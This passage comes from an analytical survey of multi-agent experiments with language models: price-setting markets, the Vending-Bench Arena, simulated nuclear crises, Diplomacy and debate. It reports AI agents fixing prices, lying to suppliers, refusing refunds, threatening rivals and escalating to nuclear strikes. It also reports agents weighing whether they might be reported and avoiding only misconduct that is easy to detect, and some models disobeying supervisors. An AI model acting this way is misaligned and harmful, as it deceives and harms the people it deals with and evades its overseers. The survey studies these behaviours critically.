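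Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of identical patient sellers. Prices averaged 2.00 with three sellers, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five, though prices in the five-seller markets never settled. They report the four-seller price as 11% above the competitive level, but they use the competitive price for two sellers. The four-seller price was 23% above Lee's competitive price for four sellers, which is 1.33. Adding competitors made high prices harder to sustain, but the effect was smaller than the reported percentages suggest.

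### Same model, different set-up

Other experiments with the same or related models cast doubt on Lee's claim that the tendency to collude is a fixed characteristic of the model. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) used the same demand formula in markets where two or three sellers all ran the same model. (Dohun Lee is a different researcher from Jun Yeong Lee.) Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.79 with four sellers, scored 0.37 with two and 0.19 with three. Collusion should be easier with fewer sellers, so differences in the set-up probably explain much of the gap. Lee and Park's agents saw only the previous period's prices and had to reason step by step before choosing a new one. Their index also averaged all 300 periods, including the early ones before prices settled.

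Larger models from the same developers colluded more in these markets. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an index of 0.98 and GPT-5 reached 0.56, and both stayed above the competitive level with three sellers. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, copies of GPT-5.2 had an index of about 0.43. The endless drifting in Lee's markets therefore seems specific to GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning rather than general to OpenAI's models.

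Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, show that the software around a model can strongly affect prices. In one arrangement, an agent saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period. In another, it saw only a summary of its own results and chose a set of prices, with a probability for each, to use over the next 25 or 50 periods. When both sellers used the first arrangement in a market where the cheaper seller took every customer, prices stayed high and consumers kept 15% of the total surplus. When both used the second, prices fell close to the competitive level and consumers kept 95%.

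The information the models received affected prices more than the form of their answers did. In a market with the same kind of demand as Lee's, asking the models for probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the extra markup. Lee's agents had a table of everyone's prices and chose a new price every period, so their setup was much closer to the one that produced high prices.

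A leader and a follower can also emerge when both sellers run the same model in different ways. Bichler and colleagues paired two Gemini 3 Flash agents, one choosing single prices and the other choosing probabilities. In the last 100 periods, the first always charged the highest price allowed. The second matched that price two-thirds of the time and charged one step less otherwise, which earned it 66% of the profit.

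Changing the model can reverse which seller benefits. In another market, one Gemini 3 Flash agent had the full history and its rival had a summary, and the rival took 86% of the profit. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with medium reasoning, ran both sellers, the one with the full history took 96%. Each result comes from a single run, so we can't tell how often either outcome occurs.

These markets are also much simpler than real ones. Costs never change, no new competitors enter, and most sellers offer equally good products. Lee used one prompt throughout, and a firm that cares about its prices might pay for a stronger model with more reasoning. The ranking of the four cheap models will probably change with their next versions.

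Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. But as Keppo and colleagues point out, these systems are too new to have produced public data on a useful scale, so nobody has yet shown that they collude outside the laboratory. The closest field evidence comes from older pricing software at German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

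## Simulated vending businesses that can write to their rivals

In Vending-Bench Arena, agents built on different developers' models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. Unlike the sellers in Lee's markets, these agents can email each other, trade goods and send money. Andon Labs, the AI safety company that runs the arena, scores each agent only on its own final bank balance. The agents' messages and private reasoning usually show who proposed explicit collusion, who accepted and who later broke the deal.

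### A year at the machine

The arena grew out of a test for single agents. Petersson (2026), one of the company's founders, says in the talk *Vending-Bench* that in 2024 the founders wanted to know whether an agent could keep making coherent decisions over a long period, and were not looking for cartels.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives the basic rules. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its location. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, and moves the goods from storage to its vending machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. An agent that fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

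Some of the simulated suppliers overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Unhappy customers write to demand refunds. An agent can cheat suppliers, customers or rivals, but only the rivals are other agents with their own balances.

In the July 2026 round, agents knew that their rivals were AIs but saw only human pseudonyms, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. A Claude agent could not tell from a name whether it was writing to another Claude or to an OpenAI model. Deliberate loyalty to models from the same developer therefore probably does not explain who colluded with whom.

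Price agreements are harder to keep in the arena than in Lee's markets, because customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose three machines sell cans that cost $1.00 each, 30 customers come each day, and all three owners have agreed to charge $2.50. Each sells ten cans and makes $15. If one owner drops the price to $2.49 and takes all 30 customers, its profit rises to $44.70 and the others earn nothing. Under Lee's demand formula, a one-cent cut would bring in at most 4% more customers.

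### Opus 4.6 and its cartel

In the round that Andon Labs reported in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 played against the older Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 devised a price-fixing scheme on its own and recruited all three rivals, according to the fan site Claude World. The business magazine Inc. quotes a message in which Opus 4.6 told one rival that it was already coordinating with "Owen Johnson", GPT-5.2's pseudonym. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Opus 4.6 congratulated itself on the result.

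Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers. It told one that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, when it had also been ordering from others. The supplier cut its prices by 40%. At the end of the year, Opus 4.6 listed its refusal to pay refunds among its successful strategies.

A rival that runs short of stock is also vulnerable, because an empty machine earns nothing and still costs $2 a day. An agent with spare goods can set the price the rival pays for them and attach conditions. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, used supply leverage to dictate a competitor's prices. The pricing experiments could not have revealed this form of exploitation, because their sellers never traded with each other.

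### GPT-5.5 against Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 behaved much like Opus 4.6, but it lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the arena. Opus 4.7 invented quotes when negotiating with suppliers, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none.

GPT-5.5 took part in price cartels in that round, but its win suggests that an agent could do well without cheating its suppliers or customers.

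### The milder Opus 4.8

Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in May and found that it still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs did not find it lying to suppliers or trying to control a rival's supplies.

The arena has a tool for reporting unfair behavior to management, and in one exchange Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion. It decided that the rules did not prohibit coordinating prices, accepted the rival's proposal and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened agents that charged less than the agreed price, warning one that Opus 4.8 and another partner had much deeper reserves and would outlast it in a price war.

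Sellers in Lee's markets had to infer the risk of punishment from past prices. Opus 4.8 could simply describe it to its rivals.

Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but its better conduct doesn't explain all of the shortfall. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept the price of Coke well above its competitors' even after sales had stopped. It also paid suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did. Opus 4.7's invented quotes may explain part of that difference, but Opus 4.7 may also have bargained harder.

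### Fable 5 makes the first move

In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five games. Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals and GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined cartels in the earlier round.

Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". But later in the same run, when competitors kept undercutting each other by pennies, it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In another case, it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices. It still finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

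Part of the explanation may be that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But the share of its emails that dealt with coordination was also more than twice as high, which implies that it sent at least twelve times as many coordinating emails.

Five games is a small sample, but the company also compared the two models in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did in 4 of 12. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that Fable 5 colluded more, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude.

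### July: broken promises

The July round brought together Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with an average of about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both wrongly report that Opus 5 earned $11,182 in competition. That was its average when it ran a machine alone. The mistake makes the model that broke the most agreements look like the winner.

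Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. At one point it recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later made similar proposals anyway. Some proposals set a minimum price, while others divided the products so that each machine would have certain items to itself. The only seller of water at a location can charge a high price without any further agreement. Rivals can also easily check whether a machine is stocking an item it agreed not to sell.

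The agreements often failed. Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

Those counts show that Opus 5's promises were unreliable, but not that it was the least reliable partner. A model that breaks 11 of its 30 agreements has still kept 63% of them, which is a better record than that of a model that makes two and breaks both. A fair comparison requires knowing how many agreements each model made. Any count of collusion in the arena has the same problem, because an agent that rarely writes to its rivals has few chances to collude with them or betray them.

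Models that broke agreements did not clearly earn more money, either. Opus 5 broke by far the most agreements and came second, though only about $400 behind. Its solo results varied much more than that, with a reported margin of about $2,100 either way, so the top two could easily switch places in another six games.

Opus 5 saved a little money by refusing refunds but still finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in total over its six games, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol's figure covers the same six games, Opus 5 spent about $108 less per game on refunds.

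TechFeed notes that Anthropic had announced in the same month that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because a model can be honest with its user and still deceive the people it deals with on the user's behalf. But a buyer choosing an agent to negotiate or set prices could not have predicted the July results from Anthropic's claim.

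### September: no cartels, plenty of lies

Two months later, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 played four games against each other without colluding. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games.

This table gives the average final balances for both rounds, with the results from solo runs for comparison.

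| Round | Model | Arena | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | $9,619 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | $11,182 |
| July | Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | $14,428 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | $9,235 |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | $10,537 |

A good solo result does not guarantee a good result in the arena. Opus 5 earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol in solo runs but less in the arena, and the same happened with Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5. Both arena gaps were small.

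The July agreements also don't seem to have protected profits. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 earned a combined 69% as much in the arena as they did alone. The three September models, which made no agreements, earned 78%. These are different models, so the comparison is rough, but successful cartels should have raised the July figure. Perhaps the agents broke their truces too quickly to benefit from them.

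All three September models deceived suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning showed it had made the number up on purpose. The detailed examples come from solo runs.

Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. For example, it said a can of Coke had cost $0.95, when it had paid about $1.20. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested from its current supplier and been refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

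Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, it told a different supplier that its other wholesaler already charged $2.45. It also lied to rivals, and wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol also invented a supplier quote, kept goods it had never been charged for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

Lying helped agents more clearly here than in Zhu and colleagues' *PieArena*, where agents gained almost nothing by lying more than their opponents. A supplier in Vending-Bench may lower its price when an agent makes a claim about a rival's quote that the supplier can't verify. But lying wasn't necessary for a high score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo average of any model, $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

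### Does a developer's model keep colluding?

The tendency to collude rose and fell across successive Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude and wrote that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. The later Opus 4.6 organized a cartel. Opus 4.8 mostly joined schemes that other agents had started, while Fable 5 started schemes itself, as Opus 4.6 had. Opus 5 colluded in every game, and Opus 5.5 colluded in none.

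The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is too large to dismiss as luck, even with so few games. If both models had been equally likely to collude, the chance that the six games with collusion would all be Opus 5's and the four without it all Opus 5.5's would be 1 in 210. The two models faced different opponents, and a cartel needs at least two willing members, but this doesn't explain the thirty times Opus 5.5 itself decided against colluding.

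OpenAI's models changed too. GPT-5.2 joined Opus 4.6's cartel. GPT-5.5 joined cartels in one round and refused them in the next. Since the model was the same, the change must have come from its opponents, the set-up or chance. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, while GPT-6 Sol did not collude.

Among Anthropic's models, lying to suppliers lasted longer than collusion. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 all lied to suppliers, but Opus 4.8 did not. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to a supplier. A company that had chosen OpenAI because of GPT-5.5's record would have been wrong to expect the same honesty from GPT-6 Sol a few months later.

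Opus 4.8 fixed prices but didn't lie to suppliers, while Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers but didn't fix prices. Training a model to refuse price fixing may therefore not prevent other misconduct.

### Few games, one goal and no penalties

The rankings in each round are weak evidence about which model is the best competitor. If three equally good models play four games, one of them will win at least three about a third of the time by chance. GPT-6 Sol's September win is more convincing because the model also did much better than the other two when running a machine alone.

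A more serious problem is that the instructions push agents toward misconduct. The system prompt for Vending-Bench 2 tells the agent that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year. The round between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also instructed agents to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance. An agent could reasonably read this as permission to act ruthlessly, much as the rules of a bluffing game allow players to bluff.

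Yet GPT-5.5 had the same goal and paid every refund, so the goal alone can't explain why Opus 4.7 paid none, although it may explain why both joined cartels. Business owners are also likely to give their agents similar goals, often without thinking to prohibit lying or price fixing. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion lowered its prices almost to cost, so a similar instruction might have changed these games considerably.

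Agents also had little reason to fear punishment. In July, every complaint to management received the same automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and no action followed. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. A real company that behaved this way could face lawsuits and fines, and lose customers.

The prospect of penalties did influence Opus 4.8. It turned down one proposal because colluding was risky and probably against the rules, and Andon Labs concluded that the model generally declined unethical actions to avoid bad consequences rather than on principle. Such a model might behave well only if a regulator investigates complaints.

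The known end date may also have made promises less reliable. An agent that breaks an agreement on the last day loses no future business. If every agent expects this, promises about the day before become less reliable too, and the same reasoning can extend back through the year. Lee's sellers did not know when their game would end, so they had no final day to plan for. Recording when in the year each truce broke would show whether the known end date mattered.

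### Agents that know the market isn't real

Models in the arena often recognize that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 argued that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If a model thinks nobody can be hurt, its willingness to fix prices may be weak evidence of what it would do in a real shop.

Andon Labs accepts that models use the simulation as an excuse, but points out that Fable 5 still refused many things on ethical grounds, including insurance fraud that the testers tried to get it to commit. To the testers, some of the actions it refused seemed less harmful than those it took. If Fable 5 had believed that nothing in the simulation mattered, it should not have objected to fraud. The company speculates that Fable 5 avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm. Quiet price coordination and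 small lies to suppliers are harder to detect than insurance fraud.

This reply shows that Fable 5 kept some of its limits even though it knew it was in a simulation. It doesn't show that Fable 5 would fix prices if the customers were real, because the model may consider fraud wrong everywhere but price fixing acceptable in a game.

Awareness can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.8 sometimes tried to work out what punishments the designers might have programmed into the simulation. Opus 5.5's refusals in September could have a similar explanation if it suspected a test, and the improvement might then not carry over to real businesses. Andon Labs also operates real vending machines. Having agents from two developers run competing machines, with real customers and a human able to cancel any harmful agreement, would provide much better evidence than another simulated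 year.

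## Simulated nuclear crises between models from three developers

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, simulated nuclear crises between language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers and threatened each other with nuclear weapons. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

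GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's flagship at the time. The other two were mid-tier models, and Claude Sonnet 4 was nine months old when the paper came out. Differences in how the three behaved may therefore reflect the models' tier or age rather than their developers.

### A ladder of thirty moves

The two states are loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has the better nuclear arsenal and the other has the bigger army. Each turn, both sides simultaneously choose one of 30 options. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each one a number for scoring. This table shows some of the options.

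| Value | Move | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender | Withdraw unconditionally and pay reparations |
| −5 | Minimal concession | Make a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| 0 | Return to start line | Move all forces back to their pre-crisis positions |
| 80 | Major conventional operations | Launch a full-scale assault without nuclear weapons |
| 125 | Nuclear signaling | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
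| 350 | Nuclear threat | Target the rival's forces and demand withdrawal |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | Strike a military target with a tactical weapon |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Carry out several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning | Prepare a strategic strike and offer a last chance |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Attack the capital and population centers |

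The side with the higher move gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A side that leads by five points wins immediately. Otherwise, the side with more territory wins when time runs out. Threats at 850 and 950 count as 350 until either side has used a nuclear weapon. The game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose 1000 on the same turn, so a side that starts an all-out nuclear war alone can win.

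Moves at 125 or above also carry a 5–15% risk of an accident, which raises the move by one to three steps. The side that had the accident learns the harsher move was unintended, but its rival sees only the move itself.

### Three turns of one crisis

At the start of each turn, a model reviews what its rival announced and did over the last five turns and rates the rival's credibility. The review goes back further for large nuclear surprises. The model then forecasts the rival's next move. Finally, it publicly announces a move and privately chooses its real one, which can be different. According to Payne's detailed description, neither side sees the other's announcement until both have moved.

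In one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, Payne set a limit of 20 turns and told both sides that defeat would destroy their government. GPT-5.2 was behind on territory near the end.

1. On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), and did so.
2. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat (350) but launched a conventional assault (80).
3. On turn 19, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's "say-do gaps" and forecast an all-out conventional attack (100). GPT-5.2 announced several tactical nuclear strikes (725) and chose exactly that. An accident then raised the move by three steps to all-out nuclear war, and Gemini lost.

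Payne says GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint here, but the moves don't clearly show deception. The turn-19 announcement was true, and Gemini could not yet see it. GPT-5.2's private reasoning that turn was about losing on territory with one turn left, and it described the strikes as strictly limited to military targets. A simpler explanation is that Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's past behavior and underestimated how much the approaching deadline would change it.

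Claude made a similar mistake in a 12-turn standoff. On turn 11, it was ahead by 3.98 points and forecast that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead made a strategic nuclear threat and won outright, a swing of about nine points in at most two turns.

### Wins and nuclear use

The first table gives the results of the 18 games between different models, with the first-named model's wins listed first.

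| Pairing | No deadline | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 3–0 | 2–1 | 5–1 |
| Claude and GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 | 3–3 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.2 | 1–0 | 2–3 | 3–3 |

Claude won eight of its 12 games, GPT-5.2 six and Gemini four.

The second table shows how far each model escalated. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of any game against itself. The counts are calculated from Payne's percentages.

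| Model | Sides reaching 450 or more | Sides reaching 850 or more | Sides reaching 1000 | Average move, no deadline | Average move, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 12 | 9 | 0 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini | 11 | 4 | 1 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 78 | 200 |

Gemini's all-out war was deliberate, but both of GPT-5.2's came from accidents. In the second case, it had chosen a final nuclear warning (950).

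Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), like many other outlets, reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games (20 of 21). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. But the figure counts any move at 450 or above as nuclear use, including threats at 850 and 950 in which nobody fires anything, and moves that passed 450 only because of an accident. The share of games with a deliberate nuclear strike may therefore be lower.

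Nuclear use was also much less common per turn than per game. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that even the most aggressive model made moves at 450 or above in no more than 11% of turns.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne finds alarming. The mildest move the models made was a return to the start line, which means pulling all forces back to their pre-crisis positions. They chose it 45 times, or about 7% of the time. But the scoring gave them little reason to concede. A side that offers a symbolic concession loses slightly more territory than one that returns to the start line, and the rules give it nothing in exchange. Returning to the start line is also a substantial step back, even though Payne classes it as neutral.

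Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made a rival back down. Rivals de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves that had an observable response. For moves at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another.

The models also made 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and rivals de-escalated after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out. Claude made 34 and followed through more reliably, but rivals de-escalated after 29% of its threats. A better reputation for following through seems to have made little difference to rivals' immediate response.

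### How deadlines changed GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 reached 450 on only one of the six sides it played without a deadline, but on all eight it played with one. Its win rate also rose, from none of four games to six of eight, but this is weaker evidence because it comes from so few games.

The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways from those without. In one, Payne told each side that its rival was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another prompt, Payne wrote that "all options must be considered", including nuclear weapons. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines can't be fully separated from the rest of the scenario.

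The best evidence that deadlines mattered comes from a 15-turn race for mineral deposits, because its instructions didn't mention nuclear weapons or national survival. The side with more territory on the last turn would get all the deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on turn 15. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

Claude and Gemini escalated about as much with deadlines as without, but GPT-5.2 escalated more with them. A company that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have judged it far safer than it was under a deadline. Payne suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a strong but conditional preference for restraint, but can't check this without access to OpenAI's training.

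### Trust and bluffing

Payne counted an announcement as honest if it was within 50 points of the actual move. By that measure, 75% of GPT-5.2's announcements were honest, compared with 72% of Claude's and 50% of Gemini's. When a move differed from the announcement, GPT-5.2 usually did less than it had announced, while Claude usually did more. Rivals rated GPT-5.2 and Claude "highly credible" about half the time and Gemini only 21% of the time.

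According to Payne, Claude built trust when little was at stake and then exploited it. Its moves matched its announcements 84% of the time below 200, but went further than announced 70% of the time between 200 and 500 and 60% of the time above 500.

The ladder's spacing probably exaggerates this pattern. Options below 100 are mostly ten points apart, so a model that announced limited sanctions (20) and then ordered air strikes (60) counts as honest. Most options above 250 are at least 100 points apart, so going one step beyond the announced option counts as a broken promise.

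Accidents may exaggerate it as well, because they happen only at nuclear levels and always escalate the move. They affected 46 moves in 18 of the 21 games. By Payne's rates, the three models together went beyond their announcements about 105 times. If those rates include accidents, as the figures for turn 19 above do, up to 46 of the 105 cases could have been unintended.

No model told its rival that an escalation had been an accident, even though Payne prompted the models to consider doing so. The rivals treated accidents as evidence of bad faith, which Payne compares to the human error of blaming a person's character for something that circumstances caused. But the rivals had no direct way to tell an accident from a deliberate escalation, so their suspicion was at least partly reasonable.

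The models' descriptions of each other can reflect the roles they were assigned as well as how they played. Claude called GPT-5.2 a systematic bluffer, based on moves it had seen. GPT-5.2 called Gemini's side erratic and dangerously tolerant of risk, but it was citing the profile Payne had written for the rival leader. One of the two fictional leaders is supposed to be unpredictable whichever model plays the part. When Claude played that leader, it also wrote about using a reputation for unpredictability to keep its rival guessing.

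Each model played both leaders, so the role alone doesn't explain why Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none.

The models' forecasts also differed in accuracy. Claude's were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much, while Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out.

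### One model's habits or the pairing?

Three games in the same scenario, which tested each side's reliability as an ally, show how much the pairing could matter. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going above 125. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575 and finished in 19 turns, while Claude and Gemini reached 850 and finished in 16.

GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in this scenario, so the middle result of 575 must have come from Claude alone, through either a deliberate move or an accident.

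The totals suggest that one-sided escalation was common. At least one side reached 450 in 20 games, and 32 sides reached it in all, so both sides did in 12 of those games and only one did in the other eight. At least three of those eight were open-ended games in which GPT-5.2 stayed below 450 and its opponent reached it anyway. GPT-5.2 lost all three.

In open-ended crises, the habits of Claude and Gemini account for most of the escalation. The pairing affected how quickly a crisis escalated and whether the other model matched the aggressor. Under deadlines, GPT-5.2 also escalated, so the same pairing could produce a very different crisis. Each model played itself only once, so the effect of the pairing can't be measured more precisely.

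In earlier experiments, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single model play every country in a simulation, so the results could not show how different models behave toward each other. They repeated the simulation with five models, one at a time. All five escalated and entered arms races, and there were rare cases of nuclear use.

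*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from Xu and colleagues (2025) for 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. These results make it less likely that escalation requires models from different developers.

### Broken promises in Diplomacy

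In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe in the early twentieth century. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. An army often needs another player's support to succeed, but players can break their promises to give it. Unlike Payne's two leaders, the players can form alliances.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested models from several developers in the board game Diplomacy and tracked whether they kept their promises. The models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept promises of defense or neutrality more often, perhaps because those were easier to keep. Betrayals were more common between neighbors, who are natural allies early in the game and rivals later.

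All the models broke the same kinds of promises most often, which suggests that the situation mattered as well as the model. But Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 were aggressive, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most diplomatic, and Mistral-Small was unpredictable. Payne's "madman" was Gemini 3 Flash, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gives little evidence that Google's models have a lasting style, though the two games are too different to show that the newer model is more hostile.

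The main opponents were Mistral-Small and Devstral-Small, both from Mistral, so a model's apparent style may partly reflect how it behaves toward those two.

### Do the rules reward escalation?

According to the critique on LessWrong, Payne's game linked aggression to winning, and its accidents could only make matters worse. The scoring supports both points. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists escalation introduced by the referee among the main failures of wargames with language models. Payne's referee was a set of fixed rules rather than a model, but it caused two of the three all-out wars.

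The scoring doesn't determine every move, however. In the scenario that warned of an imminent nuclear attack, Claude doubted the intelligence, opened by returning to the start line and eventually won. Gemini faced the same warning in a game against GPT-5.2 and launched all-out war on turn 4.

Another objection is that the models were retelling Cold War stories rather than responding to the crisis. Payne answers that a familiar setting lets the models use what they know about strategy, that each model played both sides, and that the same setting produced three very different styles. The shared setting doesn't explain why the models differed, but it could still explain what they had in common, including their frequent use of nuclear weapons and refusal to concede.

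Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' failure to de-escalate on the texts they learn from. Classic works on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models reveal little about how human leaders would behave. Payne's main concern in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) is that models are starting to advise human strategists, who might act on a model's tendencies.

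The closest thing to a replication suggests that the escalation came from the goals of the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

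League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't name the models. Their models also repeated history in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the board. Such models may also be following a familiar story in a nuclear crisis, though Payne's models at least changed their behavior depending on the rival and the deadline.

League and Dawson propose testing where escalation comes from with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, changing only whether the model receives a goal and whether it chooses from a menu. They would then repeat the runs with other models. Payne's tournament gave every model a menu and a contest to win, so its results can't show how much GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini would escalate against each other if nobody told them to win.

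## Mixed groups of models answering questions together

In multi-agent debate, all the agents share the goal of answering a question correctly, whereas in the negotiations, markets and crises described so far, each agent had its own interests to protect. Unlike the debaters in oversight by debate, they don't have to defend an assigned side.

The usual procedure has three steps.

1. Each model answers the question separately and explains its reasoning.
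2. Each model reads the others' answers and explanations, then answers again. This step often repeats for two or three rounds.
3. The group adopts the answer that most of its models give in the last round. In some versions, a judge model chooses instead.

Models can talk each other out of good answers, though the hope is that they will catch each other's mistakes. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*) gives an example in which three agents had to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, the first two switched to "laughter" and the third to "pleasure", so the majority answer changed even though no agent had found a mistake in another's reasoning.

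### What a vote gains without any discussion

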